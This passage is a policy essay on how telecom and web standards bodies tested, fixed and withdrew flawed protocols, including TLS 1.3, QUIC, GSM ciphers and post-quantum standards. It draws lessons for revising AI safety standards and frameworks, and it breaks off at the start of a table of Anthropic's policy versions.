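The Firefox Beta trial is probably the most trustworthy, because each of the 160,809 browsers that completed it tried every variant five times, in shuffled order, against the same address. A variant failed only if all five attempts failed, so the trial counted persistent blocking but not temporary faults. Draft 18 did clearly worse than TLS 1.2, but the repaired version was not distinguishable from TLS 1.2. In the Nightly trial, none of the differences was statistically significant.

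Trials of TLS 1.3 produced different estimates of how often it made connections fail. In October 2017 its editor, Eric Rescorla, compared the additional failures that three companies saw. Facebook found almost none, Firefox about 1.5% and Chrome about 3.4%. The companies had used different methods and different mixes of phones, home computers and office machines. If Facebook had run the only trial, the working group might have published a protocol that failed for millions of people.

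### The fix, and the one they rejected

In his message, Rescorla gave the group two options. The first was for the browser to try again with TLS 1.2 whenever TLS 1.3 failed. Browser makers had added similar retries for compatibility when TLS 1.2 was new, but an attacker on the network could fake a failed connection and so push any browser down to the oldest version it still supported. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack on SSLv3, the predecessor of TLS. Hardly any connections used SSLv3 by then, but the retries let an attacker force most of the web back onto it.

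They chose the second option, making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2, an idea that came from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook. In TLS 1.2, a browser that returns to a website can resume its earlier session, and the server then does not send its certificate again. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so a new handshake could look like a resumed one to a middlebox. To make the resemblance closer, engineers put a meaningless value in the old session number field and brought back an empty compression field and a message called ChangeCipherSpec. None of this affects the cryptography. Chrome's developers tested variants in successive browser versions up to version 63, and the working group adopted the result in draft 22.

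The repair took most of 2017, partly because each variant had to wait for a new browser version to reach users. In December, the Chromium developers called the middlebox problem basically the last thing holding up the standard. Chrome 65 and Firefox 60 then turned TLS 1.3 on by default, and by May 2018 its share of connections to Cloudflare had risen from 0.06% to between 5% and 6%.

Wider trials kept revealing faults. Chrome 63 enabled what was effectively draft 22 of TLS 1.3 for 95% of the ordinary users who had updated, and the web pages that control some Canon printers stopped working. Benjamin (2017) explains in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* that the printers used an old software library with an experimental feature numbered 40, the same number TLS 1.3 used for one of its essential fields. Researchers who had already studied the library had no evidence that any version with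 this feature had ever been sold. Benjamin suggested a new number, and the working group changed the field's number to 51.

Benjamin's team had bought one of the printers to confirm the fault. They had also bought a Cisco firewall, which copied parts of the browser's message that it did not understand. Until then, Google had declined to identify faulty products. Kario had complained about this secrecy on the mailing list, in *TLS 1.3 draft 22 middlebox interaction*. The complaint was partly fair, because other companies could not check the diagnosis or avoid the same devices.

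Reviewers could not have found these faults by reading. TLS 1.2 was clear about version numbers, and the middleboxes violated it. The formal models included a browser, a server and an attacker, but no badly programmed firewall. Sullivan argues that developers build for the traffic they see, so if a field that is supposed to vary never does, somebody will write a program that assumes it can't. Benjamin has proposed a remedy called GREASE, in which browsers regularly insert random unknown values so that servers that can't handle them fail early, while there are few of them.

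Chromium reported in 2018 that draft versions of TLS 1.3 could not test one part of the protocol, a signal that warns a browser if an attacker is trying to force an older version on it. The developers already knew the signal would cause trouble with the same Cisco firewalls. A committee that pilots a draft AI evaluation should also expect some parts to go untested, since some requirements may only take effect once the standard is final.

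### QUIC and testing every day

TLS 1.3 had large trials, but each was a separate project. The developers of QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much of the web's traffic and uses the TLS 1.3 handshake, first tested pairs of programs by hand and entered the results in a shared spreadsheet. Marten Seemann and Jana Iyengar then built the QUIC Interop Runner to automate part of this testing. They described it in 2020, a year before the IETF published QUIC.

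Each team supplies its client and server in a standard software package. The runner connects every client to every server across a simulated network and runs a list of scripted tasks. The programs must complete a handshake, transfer files, recover when packets go missing, resume an earlier connection and change keys partway through. The results appear on a public grid with clients along one side and servers along the other. With 12 of each, there are 144 pairings for every task, far too many to repeat by hand.

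The grid also helps developers find the cause of a failure. If one client fails against a single server, either could be at fault, but if it fails against all 12, its developers should probably check their own code first. If half the clients fail against half the servers, the specification may have two plausible readings. Because the tests rerun automatically, a team that breaks something can find out within a day or so.

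This continued after publication, which makes it the closest of these practices to what an AI safety standard would need, given how often developers change their models. However, the runner's simulated network contains none of the commercial firewalls that caused draft 18 to fail, so even perfect results on its grid would not have predicted that failure.

### How a phone gets onto a network

In mobile telephony, testing is more formal and mostly happens after the specification is frozen. A 3GPP working group writes conformance tests, each of which describes a situation and the correct response. In a laboratory, test equipment simulates the network. It might send the phone a message and check that the phone replies correctly within the permitted time. Engineers write many of these tests as programs so that different laboratories run the same sequence.

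Competing companies also test their products together at Plugtests, events organised by ETSI where engineers connect their equipment and run an agreed list of tests. One long-running series covers the push-to-talk and video services that police and fire crews use. Participants agree to keep individual results confidential, and ETSI publishes only overall figures. This makes it easier for a company to bring an unfinished product that may fail in front of its rivals. When two products fail to work together because the specification is ambiguous, the engineers can submit a change request to the committee.

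Certification is the last step. The Global Certification Forum (GCF) began in 1999 and brings together network operators, manufacturers and test companies. PTCRB is a similar scheme that North American operators set up in 1997. In both schemes, a recognised laboratory runs the conformance tests for the functions and radio frequencies that a manufacturer's phone supports. GCF also requires field trials of the phone on live commercial networks with equipment from several makers. These trials catch some problems that a laboratory's more predictable simulated network would miss.

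The schemes adopt a 3GPP test only after somebody has shown that it runs correctly on a commercial test system, because a faulty test would fail good phones. New functions can therefore reach customers before certification covers them. When a manufacturer changes a certified phone, PTCRB has a procedure to decide which tests the laboratory must repeat, so a small change does not require repeating them all. An AI standard would need a similar procedure for updated models, although it is much harder to tell which of a model's abilities an update could have affected.

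The law requires neither scheme, but many operators will not accept an uncertified phone on their networks, so a manufacturer that skips certification immediately loses customers. AI developers who skip a safety test face no comparable gatekeeper unless a government or large buyers create one.

### What each kind of test proves

A conformance test checks whether one product responds as the specification requires in the situations the testers try. Even if the product passes, the specification itself could be ambiguous or wrong. Two phones can both conform and still fail to work with each other, for instance because the specification allows a choice and their makers chose differently.

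An interoperability test shows that two products work together in the situations tried. It is good at exposing ambiguity in a specification, but it can miss a mistake that both products share or that one product tolerates in the other. The servers that disconnected when a browser offered TLS 1.3 had worked for years with every browser in use, so they would have passed any interoperability test with the products of the time. A conformance test could have caught the fault in minutes by offering a TLS version that did not exist yet.

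Interoperability and conformance tests are weak evidence of security, because they mainly check what happens when every party follows the protocol. In February 2014 Apple fixed a fault in its TLS software in which a duplicated line of code, "goto fail", made the software skip a check on the server's signature. Connections to honest websites still worked because their signatures were genuine, but an attacker could have impersonated a website. A conformance test with a forged signature would have exposed the fault, but someone had to think of writing it, and attackers look for the cases nobody thought of. Conformance tests also don't catch flaws in the specification itself, so a phone that implements a broken cipher exactly as written will pass.

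An AI developer could likewise follow a standard's evaluation procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model. Interoperability has no direct counterpart in AI safety, because two models do not have to work together to be safe. But two laboratories can test the same model and compare their results.

The telecom industry handles the security of network equipment separately. 3GPP writes security tests, which include sending the equipment malformed messages and scanning it for known weaknesses. The GSMA, the operators' trade body, runs a scheme in which auditors also examine how the manufacturer develops its products and handles newly discovered flaws.

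## What did these bodies do when the next release was too far away?

When a standard contains a broken cipher, its text has to change, but the next release may be a year or more away. Standards bodies have tried to withdraw the dangerous part immediately, and they have designed protocols so that engineers can replace one part without changing the rest. The international telephone body went further and gave up fixed releases, and the main web standard no longer has them either.

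### A5/2: four years to remove a cipher

GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile standard, encrypts the radio link between a phone and the network. It originally had two ciphers, A5/1 and a weaker one, A5/2, made to comply with export controls. In August 2003, *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller) showed how to break A5/2 using a few dozen milliseconds of intercepted conversation. The attack works because GSM adds error-correcting bits to speech before encrypting it, so an eavesdropper knows some relations among the unencrypted bits without knowing what was said. A personal computer could then find the key in less than a second. By 9 September, *GSM Crack Paper* (Young, 2003) had directed a mailing list to a free copy of the paper.

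The attack threatened every phone that still contained the weak A5/2 cipher, even on networks that had never used it, because a GSM phone used the same key whichever cipher the network chose. An attacker could record a call protected by A5/1, pose as a base station, replay the network's earlier challenge so that the phone produced the same key again, and tell the phone to use A5/2. Breaking A5/2 then revealed the key to the recorded call.

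The GSMA and 3GPP set up a joint group to find a remedy. According to GSMA's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004), the group considered changing network timers, adding authentication, and using spare bits in the network's challenge to select a cipher, but decided that removing A5/2 would be quicker. Most operators worldwide used A5/2 for export-control reasons, so the GSMA first had to get permission to supply them with A5/1. In May 2004 it asked 3GPP to agree to phase out A5/2 by the end of 2005, assuming that phone makers would have no difficulty and that operators would need only a minor software upgrade.

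The phase-out missed that date. *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a history that the open-source telecom project Osmocom compiled mostly from 3GPP meeting reports, gives some of the reasons. In November 2004, 3GPP's security group approved a change request on which ciphers phones should support. Nobody knew how a phase-out would affect operators that had only A5/2, because those operators didn't take part in the meetings. In July 2006, some manufacturers were still reluctant to remove the cipher because operators, mainly in North America, were using it. Later that month, at a meeting in London, manufacturers pledged to support withdrawal by the end of the year.

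The GSMA told the remaining operators that A5/2 protected calls no better than no encryption, and that those who had not upgraded should let new phones connect unencrypted. This advice was sound, because leaving A5/2 in a phone also endangered its calls on networks with stronger encryption, though Osmocom takes it as a sign of complacency. Some operators also feared that phones would alarm customers by showing that a call was unencrypted. The GSMA pointed out that operators could turn the indicator off, a response that is harder to defend.

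In July 2007, nearly four years after the attack, delegates approved change requests that prohibited A5/2 in phones, and the GSMA issued its closure report. Operators were still changing over, although the GSMA reported very good progress. Most of the delay seems to have been spent persuading companies, some of which had no seat in the meetings. Little of it came from 3GPP's change procedure, which can handle an undisputed correction in about four months.

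The industry also had no backup cipher ready to use. 3GPP published a stronger cipher, A5/3, in May 2002 and wanted phones and networks to support it by October 2004. In May 2007 the GSMA found "virtually no support" for it. The first test on a live network took place in Switzerland, with ten phones from seven makers, in time for a meeting in November 2009. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010), by the developer Harald Welte, argues that before the A5/2 attack the industry had never thought about how to move the whole system to a new cipher.

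### GEA-1: a ban without a test

GEA-1 encrypted data, such as email and web pages, on 2G networks. An expert group at ETSI designed it in 1998, and its details stayed secret for years. In August 2011 Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette announced that they had reverse-engineered it. They broke it on stage in less than 15 minutes but did not publish the details of the attack. Two years later the standard prohibited GEA-1 in phones.

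*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) was the first full public analysis. GEA-1 uses a 64-bit key to fill three registers, which generate the stream of bits that hides the message. Two of the registers together hold 64 bits and should have 2^64 possible starting states, but the way GEA-1 fills them leaves only 2^40, about a trillion, which a computer can search. The researchers tried a million random variations of the design, and none was nearly as weak. They concluded that the weakness was probably deliberate, to satisfy export rules. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, later recovered a key in 2.5 hours on a laptop.

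Beierle and colleagues also tested six phones made between 2016 and 2018, including two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy. All six still supported GEA-1, years after the ban. Few people would have noticed, because none of the 100 operators in a survey used it. But an attacker could exploit it much as they could A5/2, by recording a session protected with a stronger cipher and then using a fake base station to make the phone reuse the key with GEA-1.

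Testing probably explains much of the difference between the outcomes for A5/2 and GEA-1. When 3GPP removed A5/2, the phone certification scheme GCF worked on test cases to check that it was gone. GCF's tests for the absence of GEA-1 became available only in January 2021, after the researchers had reported the problem. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) correctly blames manufacturers for not following the standard properly, but for eight years they could leave GEA-1 in and still get a certificate.

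The harm was probably small by then, since most data had moved to 4G and most connections also had TLS encryption. It is less certain that phones have dropped GEA-1. *New Practical Attacks on GEA-1 Based on a New-Found Weakness* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) says that various current phones still supported it, although that claim may rest on the 2021 tests.

The researchers also asked ETSI to drop the successor, GEA-2, which was stronger but still breakable. Phones were then required to support it. This time the standard changed fairly quickly. GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022) reports that 3GPP now prohibits GEA-2 in phones from Release 16 and strongly discourages it from Release 11. Release 16 had been finished since July 2020, so delegates added the ban to a frozen release instead of waiting for a new one.

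According to the same guidance, however, the vast majority of network operators may be unaware of its recommendations and use whatever their suppliers switch on by default. In 2022 it still told operators to phase out COMP128, an algorithm for checking a subscriber's identity that researchers had broken in 1998.

### Retiring old web encryption

Browser makers removed broken encryption much faster. After the POODLE attack on SSL 3.0 in October 2014, Firefox switched the protocol off in December, Chrome in January 2015 and Internet Explorer 11 in April. The IETF's formal ban, RFC 7568, followed in June. It prohibits both using SSL 3.0 and falling back to it from any version of TLS.

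TLS 1.0 and 1.1 lasted longer, partly because no single attack forced people to abandon them. The BEAST attack on TLS 1.0 appeared in September 2011, but browsers could work around it. The payment card industry gave merchants until June 2016 to stop using SSL and early TLS, then extended the deadline by two years. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. Firefox dropped them in March 2020, then restored them because some government websites with information about COVID-19 still depended on them. The IETF banned both versions in March 2021 with RFC 8996, partly because they relied on weak hash functions (the functions that condense a message before a computer signs it).

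| | Break | Rule change | Disappearance from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5/2 | August 2003 | July 2007 | New phones without it were emerging in July 2007, while networks were still changing over |
| GEA-1 | August 2011 on stage, June 2021 in full | 2013 | Still in all six phones tested for the 2021 paper |
| SSL 3.0 | October 2014 | June 2015 | Off by default in the main browsers between December 2014 and April 2015 |
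| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | September 2011 (TLS 1.0 only) | March 2021 | Blocked by default in Chrome and Firefox from mid-2020 |

Most browsers had dropped the old web protocols before the rule changed, whereas the rule on GEA-1 changed while most phones still supported it. A browser maker can update most of its users' software within weeks, and a handful of companies make nearly all browsers. In 2003, a phone usually kept the software it was sold with, and hundreds of operators ran the networks. AI developers who serve a model from their own computers are closer to browser makers. A developer that has published a model's weights is in a worse position than the phone makers because it cannot recall them.

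### Building in replaceable parts

Withdrawing an algorithm is easier if a product already supports a replacement. Engineers call the ability to switch cryptographic algorithms without redesigning the protocol "algorithm agility", and Russ Housley set out the IETF's guidance on it in RFC 7696 (2015). Each algorithm gets a number, and the two computers exchange lists of the numbers they support and choose one, so adding an algorithm requires only a new number.

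Housley also recommends putting the list of required algorithms in a separate document from the protocol. The IETF did this with ESP, a protocol for encrypting internet traffic between offices. It published the current version of ESP in 2005 and replaced the list of algorithms in 2007, 2014 and 2017 without changing the protocol document. An AI standard could also keep its tests and its thresholds in separate documents.

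Agility has a serious drawback, which the A5/2 and GEA-1 attacks both exploited. If two computers can choose between a strong and a weak algorithm, an attacker will try to make them choose the weak one, which is called a downgrade attack. Protocol designers try to prevent this by having the two sides check at the end that they saw the same messages, but the check fails if the attacker can break the weak option fast enough to forge it. Researchers published such an attack, Logjam, in May 2015. It forced browsers and servers onto keys that American export rules had weakened in the 1990s. The rules had long been relaxed, but about 8% of the million most popular web domains still supported those keys.

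Software makers keep old options because they lose users when they remove them. In Housley's example, a browser that drops a weak algorithm can no longer open some websites, so people switch to another browser. The joint announcement of 2018 avoided this problem because a user who left one big browser would have found the same restriction in the others.

Some engineers think it is better to offer no choice of algorithms. WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, has one fixed set, and if one of those algorithms breaks, everyone has to move to a new version. This prevents anyone from choosing a weaker cipher, but it works only if everyone can update quickly. TLS 1.3 is a compromise, with five sets of algorithms where TLS 1.2 had accumulated hundreds. A safety standard that permits several tests has a similar weakness, because a developer can choose the easiest one, so fewer options would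 probably be better there too.

### Keeping the spare usable

An extension point is a place in a protocol where engineers can add something later, such as the list of algorithm numbers. It can stop working if nobody uses it. With TLS 1.3, for example, some servers disconnected when offered a version newer than 1.2. In RFC 9170 (2021), Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly argue that regular use is the most reliable way to keep extension points working. One of their examples is the field where a browser gives the name of the website it is connecting to. The field allows several types of name, but the IETF has only ever defined one. So much software now assumes that type that adding another would probably fail.

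GREASE, Benjamin's scheme of sending random unknown values, exercises extension points that have no real use yet. RFC 8701 (2020) reserves sets of meaningless numbers for it. However, GREASE cannot show that a particular new feature will work, and a lazy developer could write a server that recognises the reserved numbers but still fails on other unknown ones.

Mobile networks also had an extension point. The 3GPP specification for GSM security requires that new ciphers can be introduced during the system's lifetime. Yet A5/3 went unused for years, and in 2009 delegates were still discussing whether network equipment should be able to take a new cipher through software alone. An emergency procedure in an AI standard would have a similar problem if nobody practised it.

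### The lattice findings of November 2026

New results in November 2026 tested how far this preparation had got in internet security. A large quantum computer would break most of today's public-key cryptography, so in 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published replacements. The main ones are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which a computer uses to sign data. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published work by an internal AI model that included a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice these standards use.

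CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, appeared the same day. Several members had received the results two weeks earlier. Each lattice is built from k blocks of size n. If k stays fixed, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps, which grows far more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase k for higher security. The group estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of both standards. Older attacks take far fewer operations, and even those are impractical.

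The group expects the attack to improve. It recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and build systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine algorithms from different branches of mathematics so that an attacker must break both. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, advised existing users to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of algorithm could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the attack.

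Two days later, three US government bodies issued a separate warning about older cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that they said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of classified systems to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. NIST (2026) stated on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards, and it also called for a much faster transition.

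The standards survived, but the timetable did less well. On 21 October NIST had approved its transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate the older algorithms, RSA and elliptic curves, after 2030. Six weeks later NIST was urging organisations to move faster. A sunset date is useful for planning, but new evidence can call it into question, and people then need to know whether it still holds.

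The officials did not say which systems the discoveries affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) gave an expert but unofficial reading, inferring from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than believed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the experts who could explain the problem were staying quiet, and argued that NIST, not the NSA, should speak for the government on such matters. Secrecy may have protected people who could not yet update, but engineers had to decide what to replace first without knowing what was weak. A 3GPP change request has to state its reason, but an emergency change to an AI standard might have to withhold its reason if publishing it would help an attacker.

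The episode also exposed a gap in the backup standards. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA come from the same mathematical family and that NIST's alternative to ML-KEM is unfinished. NIST has had a signature standard from a different family since 2024. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls agility the real measure of readiness, but if ML-KEM were broken, even a company with perfectly agile software would have no finished NIST standard from another family to switch to for key exchange. CIRG asked standards bodies to prioritise more diverse designs, even if they were somewhat less efficient.

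Withdrawal is much quicker before anyone depends on a standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-found attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public disclosure, according to Qtonic Quantum, a security vendor. They had known about the attack since June, so they actually took weeks, but withdrawing A5/2 took almost four years. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review before AI found the attack, so extra scrutiny by AI before publication seems worthwhile for any standard that people may attack.

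### The end of the four-year books

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes international telephone standards called recommendations. For decades the members of its telephone committee, the CCITT, approved them at an assembly held every four years. The CCITT then published the whole collection as a set of books, which were yellow in 1980, red in 1984 and blue in 1988. An engineer who finished a text just after an assembly generally had to wait almost four years for its approval.

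The cycle had the main advantage of a release, because a reader with the Red Book had one complete set of texts from one date. But telephone networks were becoming computer systems, and regional standards bodies could move faster. At the 1988 assembly in Melbourne, delegates agreed to let members approve recommendations between assemblies, by correspondence. The Blue Book was the last of the series, and the ITU has since published each recommendation separately, whenever its members approve it.

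In 2001 the ITU began using a still faster procedure for technical texts. A study group agrees that a draft is ready, and the ITU posts it for four weeks of comments. If nobody raises a substantive objection, the text becomes a recommendation, often about two months after the study group's decision. The assembly still meets every four years, but mainly to set the work programme.

The ITU kept an older, slower procedure for texts with policy or regulatory implications. Governments have months to respond, and the final decision must be unopposed. A standard for how to record a model's test results might qualify for the fast procedure, but one that set a capability threshold probably would not. The urgent parts of an AI standard could therefore be the slowest to change.

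### HTML without version numbers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published version 4.01 of HTML, the language for writing web pages, in December 1999 and did not publish HTML5 until October 2014. In 2004, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded a separate group, WHATWG, because they disagreed with the W3C about HTML's direction. In 2011, WHATWG dropped the version number and declared its text a living standard.

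The W3C kept publishing numbered editions, HTML 5.1 in 2016 and 5.2 in 2017, based partly on WHATWG's text. The two texts came to differ, so a developer could find two official answers to the same question. Browser makers mostly followed WHATWG. In May 2019 the two organisations signed an agreement under which WHATWG maintains HTML and the W3C no longer publishes a competing version. The W3C can instead endorse dated drafts of WHATWG's text.

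WHATWG normally accepts a new feature only if at least two implementers support it and no other implementer strongly objects. In practice, implementers are the makers of browser engines, the software that turns HTML into a visible page. The proposer must also supply tests for a shared public collection and report a bug to each browser that does not yet behave as the new text requires. Asking for commitment and tests before the text changes keeps the document close to what browsers do. The IETF asks for two implementations years after publication, if at all.

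Requiring implementers' support also gives a few companies a veto. That does little harm when the question is how a button should work, because a feature that browser makers refuse to build is useless. But the implementers of a safety standard are the companies it restrains. If every new requirement needed support from two developers and no strong objection from any other, the requirements they find most burdensome would be the hardest to add. An AI committee could adopt the rule about tests without the one about implementers' support.

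### What a certificate needs

WHATWG keeps a permanent copy of its text after every change, but tells readers to implement the current version. About every six months it also publishes a review draft, mainly so that companies can check their patent commitments. In January 2021, the W3C endorsed the January 2020 draft as its own recommendation. WHATWG had continued to change the current version during that year.

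A lawyer or historian can use these snapshots to check the wording on a given date. They are less useful for certification because nobody maintains them. A laboratory that tests a product against a living standard has to choose a dated copy, or nobody reading the certificate will know which version the product passed. When the editors later find a dangerous mistake, they correct only the current text, whereas in 3GPP's system a frozen release can still receive the correction. The laboratory could instead test against the latest text and repeat the test after every relevant change. That is practical when a computer can run the tests overnight, but not when they need months of preparation, as with AISI's cyber range.

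Browser makers still use fixed targets too. Since 2022, several of them have run a yearly project called Interop. They agree on a list of features and tests, then publish each browser's score throughout the year. The list stays largely fixed until the next year, so the scores remain comparable even as the HTML standard keeps changing.

Phone certification has a similar layer of criteria, which GCF numbers separately from 3GPP's releases. GCF added the two tests for GEA-1 in version 3.81.0 of those criteria. The ban on GEA-1 had been in the specification since 2013, but it began to affect certificates only when GCF added the tests.

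## How are AI safety standards revised today?

Two kinds of documents now serve as AI safety standards. Committees and public agencies write standards for the whole industry, usually over years, while developers write safety frameworks for their own models and sometimes change them within weeks. The table compares how these documents are revised. For the developers, the last column shows the time between two versions.

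| Document | Who may change it | What triggers a change | Who reviews it | Change log | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standards on AI | National standards bodies, by vote | A member's proposal, or a review within five years | The same national bodies | Foreword to each new edition | About three years for a typical standard |
| European standards for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC, at the European Commission's request | A new request, or a periodic review | National bodies, then the Commission | Foreword to each new edition | Requested May 2023, due April 2025, unfinished in late 2025 |
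| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, convened by the EU's AI Office | The AI Office's judgement, for instance when new standards appear | Companies, researchers and governments | Successive public drafts | About nine months for the first edition |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | NIST's judgement or a government instruction, with a formal review by 2028 | The public, through comments | Version table | 18 months for the first edition |
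| US testing framework | National security agencies | Not public | Not public | Not public | Two months |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and one designated officer propose, board approves | The company's judgement | The board, which consults a company trust | Yes | Six weeks between versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Named executives and an internal safety group propose | Yearly assessment, new law, new capabilities | Two company boards | Within 30 days of a material change | 16 months between the first two versions of its Preparedness Framework |
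| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The company | Its own research and experience | Internal safety councils | Blog posts with new versions | Seven months between versions 2 and 3 |

### Three years to write, five to review

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies for industry, write AI standards through a shared subcommittee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to its meetings. If a member proposes a project and enough others agree to work on it, a working group drafts the text and collects comments. The national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on a near-final draft. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, the national bodies have eight weeks for a second vote. ISO says the whole process usually takes about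 three years.

ISO asks its members at least every five years whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. For IEC, the period ranges from three to twelve years (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*). A committee can start a revision sooner or publish an amendment between editions. But a revision goes through most of the same stages as a new standard, so a committee that noticed a problem today would probably need a couple of years to publish a fix.

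The subcommittee's guidance on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, appeared in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. Its first compulsory review is due in 2028. Anthropic alone has issued nine versions of its safety framework since the guidance appeared.

ISO has a quicker kind of document, the Publicly Available Specification, for subjects that are still developing. It lasts three years, and members may extend it once, for up to three more. After that they must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. For a test that may saturate within months, a document that expires by default seems a better fit than one that stays in force until somebody objects, although three years is still a long time.

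### Europe's late standards and its quicker code

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards in support of the EU's AI Act by April 2025. The standards cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not frontier models as such. A company that follows one of these "harmonised" standards can gain a legal presumption that it complies with the matching part of the Act, so everyone involved in the drafting has a reason to contest the wording.

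After the committees missed the deadline, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its first vote could be published without a second one. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, most of them to December 2027 at the latest, so that companies would not have to comply before the standards existed.

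3GPP would have dropped the late features and kept the date. That is harder when a law sets the list of features, because a partial set of standards would have helped companies meet some of the Act's requirements but left them unsure how to meet the rest. A committee writing frontier AI standards would face the same problem if a legislature fixed the contents of the standards before the committee had a schedule.

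The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies more directly to frontier models and took much less time to write. Independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, close to a thousand participants commented on three drafts, and the final text appeared in July 2025. The process took about nine months, though it ended ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It was fast partly because the chairs made the decisions after hearing objections, without national bodies voting on each draft.

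The Act's loose review clause for such codes requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to encourage and facilitate their review and adaptation "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge. The clause sets no freeze on changes, and a new edition would need another round of drafting.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets stricter revision rules for signatories than the AI Act sets for the Code itself. Each signatory must keep a safety framework, assess it at least once a year, and record every update with a version number, a date and the reason. It must also give the AI Office access to the updated framework within five business days. These are external requirements for how companies document changes, but the companies still choose the thresholds and tests.

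### NIST's drafts and a test nobody can read

NIST numbers its AI Risk Management Framework like software, with one number for major revisions and another for minor ones. It released version 1.0 in January 2023 and promised a formal review by 2028. The framework is voluntary and covers AI in general. NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful models is closer to frontier safety, and NIST published drafts of it in July 2024 and January 2025.

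NIST documents can also change for political reasons. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity policy from the framework. No test result or new capability had prompted the instruction.

NIST has tried to help the slower committees too. In 2025 it began a pilot project in which its staff write a "zero draft", a first version of a standard, after collecting suggestions from the public. They then give the draft to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects were the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. A zero draft saves a committee the time it would take to write a first text for discussion, and it lets people contribute who can't attend years of meetings. It does not shorten the ballots, and the committee may rewrite the draft.

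The US government's newest test for frontier models came from an executive order of 2 June 2026, which asked for voluntary tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said that agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

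The outline of the process is public. Agencies build a classified benchmark, and a model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to the model before they first release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers' money, act as independent assessors.

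Agencies have a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, since published questions end up in training data. But they could announce that version 2 had replaced version 1, and whether the threshold had gone up or down, without revealing any questions. At present, a developer whose model passes in one month and fails in another cannot show the public whether the model or the test changed.

The voluntary part may also be becoming less voluntary. In December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before any advanced model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

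### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the best-documented history of any developer's framework. Its early versions grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with more capable models needing higher levels. This table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed |
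|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | |
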